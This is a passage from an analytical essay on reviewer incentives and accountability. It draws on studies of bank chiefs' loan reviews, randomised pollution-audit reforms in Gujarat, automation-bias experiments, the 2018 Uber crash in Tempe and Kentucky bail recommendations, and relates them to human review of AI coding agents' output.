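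The banks' shares also fell by 1.7% relative to the market around a new chief's first results. Sarkar and colleagues take this as evidence against an honest clean-up, since earlier studies found that investors welcome the truth. But the fall could also fit an honest clean-up, because investors who had not known about the bad loans would have had reason to sell.

### Failing borrowers in the financial crisis

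New chiefs did distinguish between borrowers when the stakes were higher. Tantri (2024), in *The Role of Bank CEOs In Zombie Lending During A Crisis*, used the same retirement rule to study the global financial crisis, when 11 of India's 27 government-controlled banks changed chiefs. In August 2008, the central bank let banks ease the terms of troubled loans without making the usual provisions. The policy was meant to help sound firms that were short of cash, but it also let banks hide losses on firms that would never recover.

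Tantri classed a borrower as low-quality if its earnings had not covered its interest payments in the year before the crisis. In any quarter, banks with a new chief were 1.1 percentage points less likely to make a new loan to such a firm, a reduction of about 29%. They were also about 30% less likely to ease the terms of its existing loans. The gap between their treatment of low-quality and other borrowers changed by 2.4 points, so they had not simply cut lending to everyone.

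In 2015 the central bank ended the special treatment and sent auditors to review the loans. The auditors' estimates of the necessary provisions exceeded the banks' own, and the gap was larger at banks whose old chief had stayed through the crisis. The auditors had the benefit of hindsight, but for both groups of banks. Firms that had borrowed from banks with new chiefs also increased their investment more, which suggests that the old chiefs had not been using superior knowledge to rescue promising businesses.

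As Tantri expected, the study found no difference in how old and new chiefs treated low-quality borrowers in normal times. Even in the crisis, new chiefs of banks that were short of capital behaved like old ones, because admitting the losses could have threatened the bank. A new reviewer is therefore not independent if an honest verdict would ruin the organisation they now run.

An old chief could also hope to retire before a failing borrower defaulted, while a new chief would probably still be in office. The old chief therefore had a smaller Cm in the reviewer's threshold, meaning a smaller personal cost of passing faulty work. This difference in when they would face blame may explain the crisis results as much as who had approved the original loans.

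### The newcomer's incentive to blame the past

A successor can also gain by exaggerating inherited problems. Large charges in the first year look like the predecessor's fault, make later years look better by comparison and build reserves that can raise future profits. Accountants call this taking a "big bath". If it explains the rise in provisions after a handover, the successor's review may also be biased, but towards overstating losses.

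Bornemann, Kick and colleagues (2014), in *Earnings baths by bank CEOs during turnovers*, tested this idea on 518 changes of chief executive at German savings banks. They added up each bank's discretionary expenses, including provisions and general reserves that need not match the risk of any particular loan. They then grouped the banks by the ratio of existing reserves to bad loans. If new chiefs were correcting lenient predecessors, they should have booked the most discretionary expenses where that ratio was low.

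| Discretionary expenses, % of total assets | Year before handover | Year of handover | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks with high reserves | 0.335 | 0.399 | 0.359 |
| Banks with low reserves | 0.329 | 0.328 | 0.359 |

The increase came at banks with high reserves relative to their known bad loans, which seemed to need it least, and nearly two thirds of it disappeared a year later. Among these banks, it was about twice as large when the new chief came from outside, or when the old one had left for a reason other than retirement. These new chiefs probably found it easier to blame their predecessors. However, some of the groups were small, and the banks could still have had bad loans that the old chief had never recognised.

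This is good evidence that some newcomers overstate inherited problems, but it does not undermine the Argentine study. Most of the change there came before the handover, when officers downgraded their own borrowers. Their successors seldom downgraded anyone, and Hertzberg and colleagues report that ratings from outgoing and incoming officers around a handover predicted default equally well. The contrast may be due to different rules, since an Argentine officer had to justify a downgrade with evidence about a particular firm, whereas a German chief could add to general reserves without identifying a single bad loan.

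### Telling leniency from harshness

A disagreement between an owner and a successor does not show which of them is biased. Suppose the owner of 100 loans expects 2 to default and the successor expects 10. If 10 default, the owner was too lenient, and if 2 default, the successor was too harsh. If 6 default, both were off by 4, so replacing the owner changed the direction of the error but not its size.

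To tell whether a reviewer is better at identifying bad loans or just stricter with all of them, researchers would also need each reviewer's verdict on every loan. Bank-wide provisions lack that detail, but they still offer some evidence of who was right, because later write-offs should use up an accurate provision, whereas the bank eventually adds any excess back to profit.

Even repayment is an imperfect test of a loan review, because the review can affect whether the borrower repays. A harsh successor who cuts off credit may cause the default they predicted, and a lenient owner can delay a default by lending the borrower more. This is less of a problem in the Argentine study, where the median firm borrowed from seven banks and could often turn to another lender.

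In the cleanest test, the owner and a successor would separately rate the same items using the same information, and researchers would then check whether the ratings were correct without acting on either verdict. This is difficult with loans but feasible with software. A company could ask the engineer who chose a coding agent and a colleague who did not to rate the same 100 changes, then run all of them in a test environment, including those that either reviewer would have blocked.

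## The Gujarat experiment on factory auditors

A factory pollution reading is easier to check than a decision on a bank loan. A second person can measure the same chimney again a few days later, whereas researchers studying loans had to wait for borrowers to repay or default. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Working with the state's environmental regulator, the researchers changed the terms on which pollution auditors worked and compared the auditors' readings with independent repeat measurements. The auditors were all people, so the trial bears on AI review only by analogy.

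### Auditors chosen by the factory

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each factory hired and paid an auditing firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the air and waste water, and sent their report to the factory and the board.

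The scheme required audit teams to have technical qualifications, barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and let the board strike off auditors who filed false reports. But the board considered the readings too inaccurate to use for enforcement, so its staff reviewed them mostly as a formality.

Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but taking and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors often skipped some measurements. A factory could shop around for a favourable report, so an auditor known for leniency would get work more easily.

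Even a true report of excess pollution can lose the auditor a client, so the reviewer's threshold is Cb/Cm, as it is for an engineer who is penalized for every delay. If losing the client (Cb) hurts the auditor more than passing a factory that breaks the limit (Cm), the threshold is above 1, and a purely self-interested auditor never reports a violation, however certain they are.

### The new terms

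The trial covered all 473 factories in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that were eligible for this kind of audit, most of them in textiles. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to new terms in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones.

Under the new terms, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year. These changes removed most of Cb, because an auditor's fee and future work no longer depended on pleasing the factory.

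The higher fee covered the average cost of doing an audit properly, but the increase alone gave most auditors little reason to start. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an audit firm that had been skipping the measurements would spend about 26,000 rupees more per audit if it took them, while its fee rose by only 21,000 rupees.

Repeat measurements, or back-checks, raised Cm. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days later. The colleges never audited this class of factory, so they were not competing with the auditors for clients. Auditors knew how likely a back-check was but not where it would happen.

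A fairly small sample can deter a reviewer who cheats often. Suppose each visit has an independent 20% chance of a back-check, in which someone measures there again. An auditor who invents the results of ten visits then has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of at least one back-check. A single mismatch proves little, since pollution varies from day to day, but a consistent gap between the auditor's readings and the back-checks is hard to explain that way.

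In the first year, the researchers announced no penalty for inaccurate readings. In the second, they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average payment at 45,000. The accuracy score was the average difference between the auditor's readings and the back-checks. Overstatements and understatements could cancel out in this average, so the score detected bias better than carelessness.

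### Readings just below the limit

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked factories that were still audited on the old terms, without warning their auditors. The clearest result was for suspended particulate matter, the small particles and droplets in smoke, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 7% of these factories were over the limit, but in the back-checks, 59% were over it.

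The auditors' readings also bunched just below the limit, with 73% of them between 75% and 100% of the permitted level. Only 19% of the back-checks fell in that range. If factories had cleaned their smoke just enough to comply, or the government had set the limit at a level that most factories could just meet, the back-checks should have bunched there too.

Some factories were much cleaner than their auditors reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring and documenting a very low one. The old system was therefore not only too lenient but also bad at telling factories apart, since it hid how clean some were as well as how dirty others were.

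The results for all pollutants can be worked out approximately from the study's regression estimates:

| Share of readings over the limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old terms | 15.5% | 44.3% |
| New terms | 33.1% | 38.5% |

Auditors on the old terms reported about a third as many violations as the back-checks found, while auditors on the new terms reported about 86% as many. The gap between the auditors' counts and the back-check counts, which the researchers use as their measure of false reporting, was 81% smaller on the new terms. The size of the gap on the old terms is a little uncertain because the researchers prioritized back-checks at factories whose auditors also worked on the new terms.

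Under the new terms, the particulate readings spread out and looked much more like the back-checks. If auditors had simply raised every reading by the same amount, the gap would also have narrowed, but the readings would have stayed bunched together. The share just below the limit fell to 39%, still well above the 14% in the back-checks. These changes suggest that many auditors had started to measure properly, but a stronger test of whether they could tell factories apart would be whether each auditor gave the highest readings to the dirtiest factories.

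Better incentives for a reviewer do not help with work that the reviewer never sees. The audits missed factories that submitted no report, about 30% of the sample in a typical year, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that these included especially dirty factories under the old audit terms.

### Cleaner factories

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of factories. On average, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories on the new terms. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the small fall in air pollution could have been due to chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the researchers' own network, describes the result as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants, which overstates the evidence on air.

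The dirtiest factories made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This fits the board's pattern of penalties. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit. Factories with extreme pollution therefore had the most to lose from an accurate report. The average reduction depends partly on a few very high readings at factories on the old terms, and falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped.

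### Which changes mattered

The researchers introduced the new terms as a package, so the trial cannot show how much random assignment, the flat fee or the back-checks each contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still invent the readings, or accept a bribe from the factory. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the back-checks. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

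The trial helps separate the effect of the terms from the effect of the people. In the second year, 15 of the 34 auditing firms worked under both sets of terms. Across the trial, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked on the new terms. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors. Higher income making firms more honest in general cannot explain it either, since that would also have improved their work under the old terms. A within-firm comparison that also used the back-checks found an effect in the same direction, but it was less certain (p = 0.12).

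The evidence that accuracy pay had an effect of its own is weaker. Reported pollution at factories on the new terms had been falling during 2009, but jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the other factories and the existing trends, when accuracy pay began in 2010. The researchers did not randomise this part, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the jump. There were also tentative signs that audit firms reported more accurately at factories on the old terms after a surprise back-check there, perhaps because they realised it could happen again.

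Some auditors were accurate even when factories chose and paid them. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared 17 auditing firms that worked on the old terms. Fifteen of them reported less pollution, on average, than the back-checks found, but the gap was statistically significant for only seven. The worst understated pollution by 1.5 standard deviations. Factories with more accurate auditors incurred fewer costly penalties, even after the researchers controlled for the pollution the board had previously found there. This is probably because cleaner factories hired trustworthy auditors to show the board that they complied. More accurate firms also seemed to earn more, but with so few firms this could have been chance.

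A reviewer who depends on the client is therefore not always lenient. If readers of the report can tell good reviewers from bad ones, a client with sound work has a reason to choose a strict reviewer. Clients with something to hide will still choose a lenient one, and in Gujarat many were available.

### After the trial

According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from the organisation that supported the study, the leaders of Gujarat's pollution board approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks in 2012. The board introduced only the first two, in 2015, after the High Court agreed. Software now assigns the auditors, so board officials cannot choose who audits a factory.

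As of 2019, however, officials were still reading the audit reports themselves instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. None of them explained why, but 3ie suggests that a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may have been the reason. Without repeat measurements, the package lacks the part that would show whether auditors had measured anything. An assigned auditor on a fixed fee has less reason to please the factory, but can still save money by inventing the readings.

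Later evidence on the scheme is not encouraging. CAG of India's *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report by the national government auditor, covers audit reports from 26 industrial units for 2017–18 and 2018–19. The air pollution readings in those reports did not match those from the board's own inspections or from automatic monitors. The mismatches do not show that random assignment failed, because the chapter does not give their direction or size. The units also included power plants and refineries, whereas the trial studied small and medium-sized factories.

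National rules introduced in 2025 are also a partial reform. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* mentions provisions for assigning auditors at random, but Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies may still hire auditors themselves. The rules forbid financial ties between auditors and the companies they audit, but leave auditors' fees to later guidelines.

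### From factories to AI systems

The closest parallel in AI review is a team that chooses who checks its work. Suppose the engineer with the coding agent can send each change to any of five colleagues. A colleague who often blocks changes may get fewer requests, which is a reason to be lenient if review work counts towards promotion. The company could assign reviewers at random and have someone else re-examine a fifth of their verdicts. Outside evaluators of AI models have a similar problem if the developer can choose and pay them.

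We can learn much less from the trial about self-review. The auditors had not built the factories or chosen their equipment, so they had no earlier decision of their own to defend. Many also seem to have known that their figures were invented. Like the Argentine loan officers, they responded to a change in incentives because they could already have reported more accurately. An engineer who overlooks a flaw in their own design may be unable to find it, whatever the reward.

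Back-checks also require a reliable second measurement. Two people who sample the same waste water with the same method should get similar results, whatever they think of the factory. But if two engineers disagree about whether a change is safe, it may take months to find out who was right. Two engineers may also agree because both missed the same fault, and paying the first to match the second would then reward the mistake.

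Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative that Rahman proposed in 2012, in which an employer secretly changes something to see whether the monitor reports it. This would be awkward in a factory, where it could mean deliberately releasing more pollution. It is easier in software, where a company can insert a known fault into a proposed change, see whether the reviewer blocks it, and remove the fault before the change goes live.

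## Accountability among people who watch automation

Psychologists have planted known faults in automated advice to measure how many of them people catch, and the participants' task is close to that of someone reviewing AI output. Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, who had a financial reason to report clean air, people who watch a reliable system usually have no reason to hide its faults, but they may miss them because they have stopped looking. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's advice, or to take the lack of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong, without checking other available evidence. Some experiments on it used simple scripted aids, and others used aids presented as AI. The fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018 involved a real AI system on a public road.

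### An aid that was usually right

*Automation*, Skitka's report on NASA-funded research, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a simplified flight simulator. They steered with a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong but said the other instruments were always right.

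Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six, so its announcements and its instructions were each 94% reliable. Students could have caught every failure by checking the instruments. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

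Too much trust in the aid does not fully explain this. The students underestimated its accuracy, believing that about 82% of its instructions were correct, so they had good reason to check the gauges. Their errors were more closely related to their sense of responsibility. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.66. But they answered that question after the task, so the correlation does not show that feeling less responsible caused the errors.

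The aid still raised the average score from about 84 correct responses to 89. Students gained about 11 correct responses on the ordinary events and lost about 6 on the 12 events where the aid failed. So a company that counted only correct verdicts could conclude that a tool had improved its reviewers' work, even though they now caught fewer of the tool's mistakes.

### A second person, and a warning

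Adding a second person made no significant difference to either kind of error in another of Skitka's experiments, in which 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, one student was the pilot and pressed the buttons. The other helped watch the instruments while solving multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Across the whole experiment, participants followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions.

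This is much worse than two independent checks would achieve. If each person independently had a 54% chance of being fooled by a wrong instruction, both would be fooled only 29% of the time (0.54²), so a pair would follow fewer than two of the six. The co-pilots may have been too busy with their multiplication, or each person may have relied on the other. Skitka cites earlier research in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as alone.

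The researchers also varied the training. They told one group that it could check the aid's instructions and a second group that it must. They told a third group to check, explained that people tend to rely too much on such aids, and described the resulting errors. The three groups followed an average of 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 wrong instructions, and only the third group did significantly better than the others. Displaying "Verify" beside each instruction did not help, and nothing the researchers tried reduced the number of unannounced events that people missed.

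Ordering people to check therefore achieved less than explaining how people go wrong. An engineer who reviews a coding agent's changes might benefit more from a list of faults that earlier reviewers missed than from a rule that someone must review every change.

### Answering for accuracy

Accountability has reduced automation bias among students. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) held participants in a flight simulation accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions, and *Check the box!* (2023) cites both as ways to reduce the bias. Accountability for accuracy is important because a reviewer who answers mainly for speed has a reason to accept whatever the system proposes.

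Other simulator experiments had similar results. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) studied two groups of people in a simulated cockpit. Those who felt accountable for their accuracy or performance showed less automation bias. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat task in which 52 students identified targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable. Even the better aid was wrong one time in five, so these students had frequent reminders to be careful.

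Imposing accountability on professional pilots did not work as well. Pilots used to computerised cockpits flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and holding them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors.

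The researchers found this link only when they looked back through the results, and careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Airline work may also have already made the pilots feel so accountable that an experimenter's request added little. Either way, the result is a reason to doubt that a company can create a sense of accountability by announcing it.

The pilots also tended to remember seeing cues that they would have expected but that had not been there. This is a problem for process accountability, because an engineer who has to explain a review verdict may sincerely describe evidence they never saw. Logs of which files the engineer opened and which tests they ran would be more reliable than their own account.

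### Being told, and having to justify

*Check the box!* also reports a newer experiment in which participants chose job applicants with the help of an AI system's dashboard. Some received only general information about the system, some learned that it could make errors, and some learned that they were responsible for the decision. Those warned about errors checked the system's output more thoroughly, but those told they were responsible did not. Participants who checked more also chose more suitable applicants.

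The warning about errors worked much as it had in Skitka's simulator. The statement about responsibility may have failed because it gave people no particular reason to expect they would have to justify the decision.

Yet expecting to justify a decision can also make people rely more on a machine. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, asked people to imagine that they owned a house and to estimate its value. Some needed the estimate to decide whether to sell. Others had to report it on a loan application, where they could expect more scrutiny. After making a first estimate, participants saw one from either an algorithm or a human estate agent, and then gave a final figure. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice, which is usually calculated as

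weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who starts at $300,000, sees advice of $340,000 and settles on $330,000 has given the advice a weight of 0.75.

When participants knew nothing about the adviser's accuracy, they relied on the algorithm more for the loan application than for the decision to sell. In a follow-up experiment, people whose goal was to be objective preferred the algorithm to the agent more strongly than people whose goal was to be accurate did. This looks like blame avoidance, because an algorithm's figure seems impartial and is therefore easier to defend than one's own guess, even if the guess is more accurate.

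Participants generally relied more on the adviser when told that its accuracy rate was high but imperfect. This effect was weaker for the algorithm in the loan application. Aghazadeh and colleagues think that people under scrutiny paid more attention to the algorithm's imperfection. The experiment is limited as evidence about review, because relying on a good algorithm is not a mistake and the two decisions differed in more than accountability. But it suggests that an engineer who expects hard questions may defer to an automatic test suite, especially if nobody has told them how often it is wrong.

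### One option left

An AI system can also change how responsible its overseer feels by limiting what the overseer can do. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people watched videos from a delivery drone in ten critical situations. In each one, participants saw six possible actions and had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the group.

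In the first nine situations, the correct action was always available, so people with one option made better and faster decisions than people with more options. But they felt less morally responsible for a crash. The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly from one another in accuracy or in how responsible they felt.

In the tenth situation, the drone crashed whatever anyone did. The researchers asked about responsibility after this crash, and people who had several options felt more responsible even though none of those options would have prevented it. Their sense of responsibility seems to have depended more on having a choice than on whether it could work. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by offering pseudo-choices, which make an overseer look and feel responsible without giving them real control.

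The people with one option could still reject it, but they did so in only about 3% of decisions, probably because doing nothing would not save the drone. An engineer who sees only an "approve" button and a deadline is in a similar position. Cummings raised the same concern about military systems in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, arguing that accountability could erode if computers weaken users' sense of moral agency. The drone experiment supports the claim about how people feel, but it did not test whether people who feel less responsible also check less.

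### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with an experimental driving system, and an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel. The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

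Uber required the operator to watch the road and the driving system, take over in an emergency, and record unusual events on a tablet. She was supposed to keep her hands just above the steering wheel and her foot just above the brake. She had completed three weeks of training and had driven this route 73 times with the system in control.

While the car was moving on public roads that night, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. One of these looks lasted 26.5 seconds. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The last few seconds went as follows:

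| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classes her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision but holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
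| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer |

Whenever the system reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Uber had also not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The one-second delay was meant to prevent violent braking after false alarms, and Uber relied on the operator to act during it. But the system did not alert the operator that the delay had begun.

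*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in the Arizona State Law Journal, raises the question of whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation. NTSB investigators concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin responding in time to prevent the crash. The operator needed to keep watching the road after the car had driven itself for 19 minutes without needing her help, but she did not need extraordinary reflexes.

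### What Uber had removed

Uber had removed several safeguards that could have made up for an inattentive operator. The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo thought that the two systems' radars would interfere with each other and that the brakes might receive conflicting commands. After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The emergency braking prevented the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

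About five months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the number of people in each car from two to one. The second person had recorded events on a laptop, and Uber considered the new tablet simple enough for the driver to use alone. The change also let the company run more test cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as Cruise, used two people in each car.

Skitka's results suggest that a second person might not have spotted Herzberg. But the students in the simulator were checking the same instruments, while a colleague in the passenger seat could also have noticed that the operator was looking down and told her to watch the road.

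A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. NTSB investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed hers. Uber had never disciplined her and had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. When managers looked at recordings, they found 18 operators breaking the phone rule in less than a year. They dismissed nine and retrained the rest.

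A brief check might have revealed the problem. If the operator's last trip was typical, a supervisor who looked at ten randomly chosen moments in the recording would have had about a 98% chance (1 − 0.66¹⁰) of seeing her look down at least once. A single downward glance would prove little, because operators also had to use the tablet, but it would have been a reason to watch more.

### Blame without control

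The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their inattention as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The agency does not assign legal blame. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020 and declined to charge Uber.

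In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyers said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat, and that she had been looking at a work messaging program on another phone. They also argued that Uber shared the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that her only job was to keep her eyes on the road.

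*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) opens with this crash. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and its builders.

One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level the operators needed, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Within two weeks, a newspaper ran a headline attributing the accident mainly to human error.

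The Tempe crash fits this description less well. The operator could see the road and could have braked, and nobody had made her look away. But she had little control over how likely she was to lose concentration. Uber decided how long she sat alone with little to do, whether the Volvo's automatic braking could act if her attention lapsed, and whether anyone would notice her habits before a fatal crash. One can hold her responsible for looking away and still think the criminal case placed too little blame on Uber.

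### Whether it pays to look

Uber's operators could lose their jobs for using a phone, and could face prosecution if someone died, yet managers still caught 18 of them using one. The reviewer's threshold does not explain this, because it applies only once a reviewer has evidence to act on, and a person watching automation must first decide whether to look.

Let k be what it costs the reviewer to look, in effort and boredom. Let f be the chance that there is a fault to find at that moment, and d the chance that looking will catch it. As before, Cm is the reviewer's personal cost of passing a fault. Looking saves the reviewer an expected f × d × Cm, so a self-interested reviewer looks when

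f × d × Cm > k

Suppose k = 1, d = 0.9 and Cm = 1,000. If 1% of outputs are faulty, looking is worth 9, which is more than k, so the reviewer looks. If the system improves and only 0.01% are faulty, looking is worth 0.09, and the reviewer stops. To get the reviewer to check again through blame alone, the company would have to raise Cm above 11,000, and it may have no penalty that large. Outcome accountability therefore weakens as the system improves. This fits research cited by the NTSB, which found that people were worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom failed.

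Process accountability does not have this weakness. If there is a probability s that someone will inspect the reviewer's checking, and a penalty P for not having looked, the reviewer looks when

f × d × Cm + s × P > k

With a 5% chance of inspection and a penalty of 20, the second term is worth 1, which is enough to make the reviewer look even when only 0.01% of outputs are faulty. This term does not depend on how often the system fails. Uber had cameras for such inspections, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, so the chance of inspection, s, was close to zero. After the crash, Uber installed cameras that alert an operator who looks away for several seconds and send a report to a supervisor. It also put a second person back in each car.

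People do not choose all their lapses, and a camera can only show where someone is looking. An operator can stare at the road without taking it in, just as an engineer can scroll through every line of a change without understanding it. Planted faults test whether the reviewer is paying attention, and they also raise f, the share of outputs that contain a fault. If 1% of outputs contain a planted fault and the penalty for missing one is 200, looking is worth an extra 1.8 (0.01 × 0.9 × 200).

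None of these measures helps when a reviewer has almost no chance of finding a fault, because the reviewer then gains nothing by looking for it. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked the gauge they needed. An engineer with ten minutes to approve 4,000 lines of unfamiliar code has the information but too little time to use it. Making that engineer answer for the result gives the company someone to blame for a failure but doesn't make the failure less likely.

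## Kentucky judges and the algorithm's bail recommendation

People who expect blame for a bad outcome have a reason to share it with a system that recommended the decision. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, looked for this effect among Kentucky judges who set bail, the conditions on which someone leaves jail to await trial. The judges could already hear an algorithm's risk rating for each defendant before the state began attaching a recommendation to it, so she could estimate the recommendation's separate effect. Like someone reviewing AI output, the judges heard a proposal and could reject it, although the algorithm was a checklist and not a modern AI system.

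### The same scores, with advice

Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, a court officer phoned a judge and described the case, and the judge decided on bail in a few minutes. A lenient decision let the defendant leave without first posting a sum of money, called money bail. The officer could also tell the judge the defendant's risk rating, which predicted whether the defendant would miss a court date or get arrested again.

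*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the checklist behind the rating. For example, a pending case added seven points and a prior felony conviction added one. The judge heard only whether the total was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24).

In June 2011, a new state law recommended lenient bail for all defendants with a low or moderate risk rating. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change the checklist. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

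About 90% of cases had a low or moderate rating, but judges had been granting lenient bail in only about 32%. The legislature would have had to set the cut-off at 4 points instead of 14 to match what judges were already doing. The recommendation therefore reflected how lenient the legislature wanted judges to be, rather than any new finding about who was dangerous.

### Two ways of isolating the recommendation

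Albright used about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Her first design, differences-in-differences, compares how two groups changed over time. Low- and moderate-risk defendants gained a recommendation in June 2011, but high-risk defendants did not. A general shift toward leniency among judges should have benefited both groups, so she subtracted the change in the high-risk group from the change in the other. Lenient decisions rose by 15 percentage points from a baseline of 31%, an increase of about 50%.

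This design assumes that nothing else affected the two groups differently when the law took effect. The same law required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, which could have changed who came before the judges. Albright removed those offences from the data. The two groups showed similar trends before the law, but she had less than three months of earlier data because the state had changed its checklist that March.

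Her second design, differences-in-discontinuities, looks only at defendants near the cut-off. Someone with 13 points is about as risky as someone with 14, but only the one with 13 gets the recommendation. After the law, crossing the cut-off from 14 to 13 raised the chance of a lenient decision by 12.7 percentage points. This gap is partly due to other differences at the cut-off: the rating changes from high to moderate, and defendants just above it are more likely to have a felony conviction. Those differences existed before the law too, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one gives an effect of 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation. Among defendants with 14 points, 16% got lenient bail, so this is an increase of about 40%.

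### Had the judges been using the scores?

The law also required judges to consider the rating, whereas considering it had been optional before. If some judges had never asked for the rating, they now received new information as well as a recommendation, so both estimates are too high.

Albright used the other cut-off, between low and moderate, to estimate how often judges had used the ratings before the law. Defendants on both sides of it got the same recommendation, so any gap there should come from the rating alone. The gap was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it. If judges who ignored the ratings would have responded to them as other judges did, then judges used the ratings in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9/9.9).

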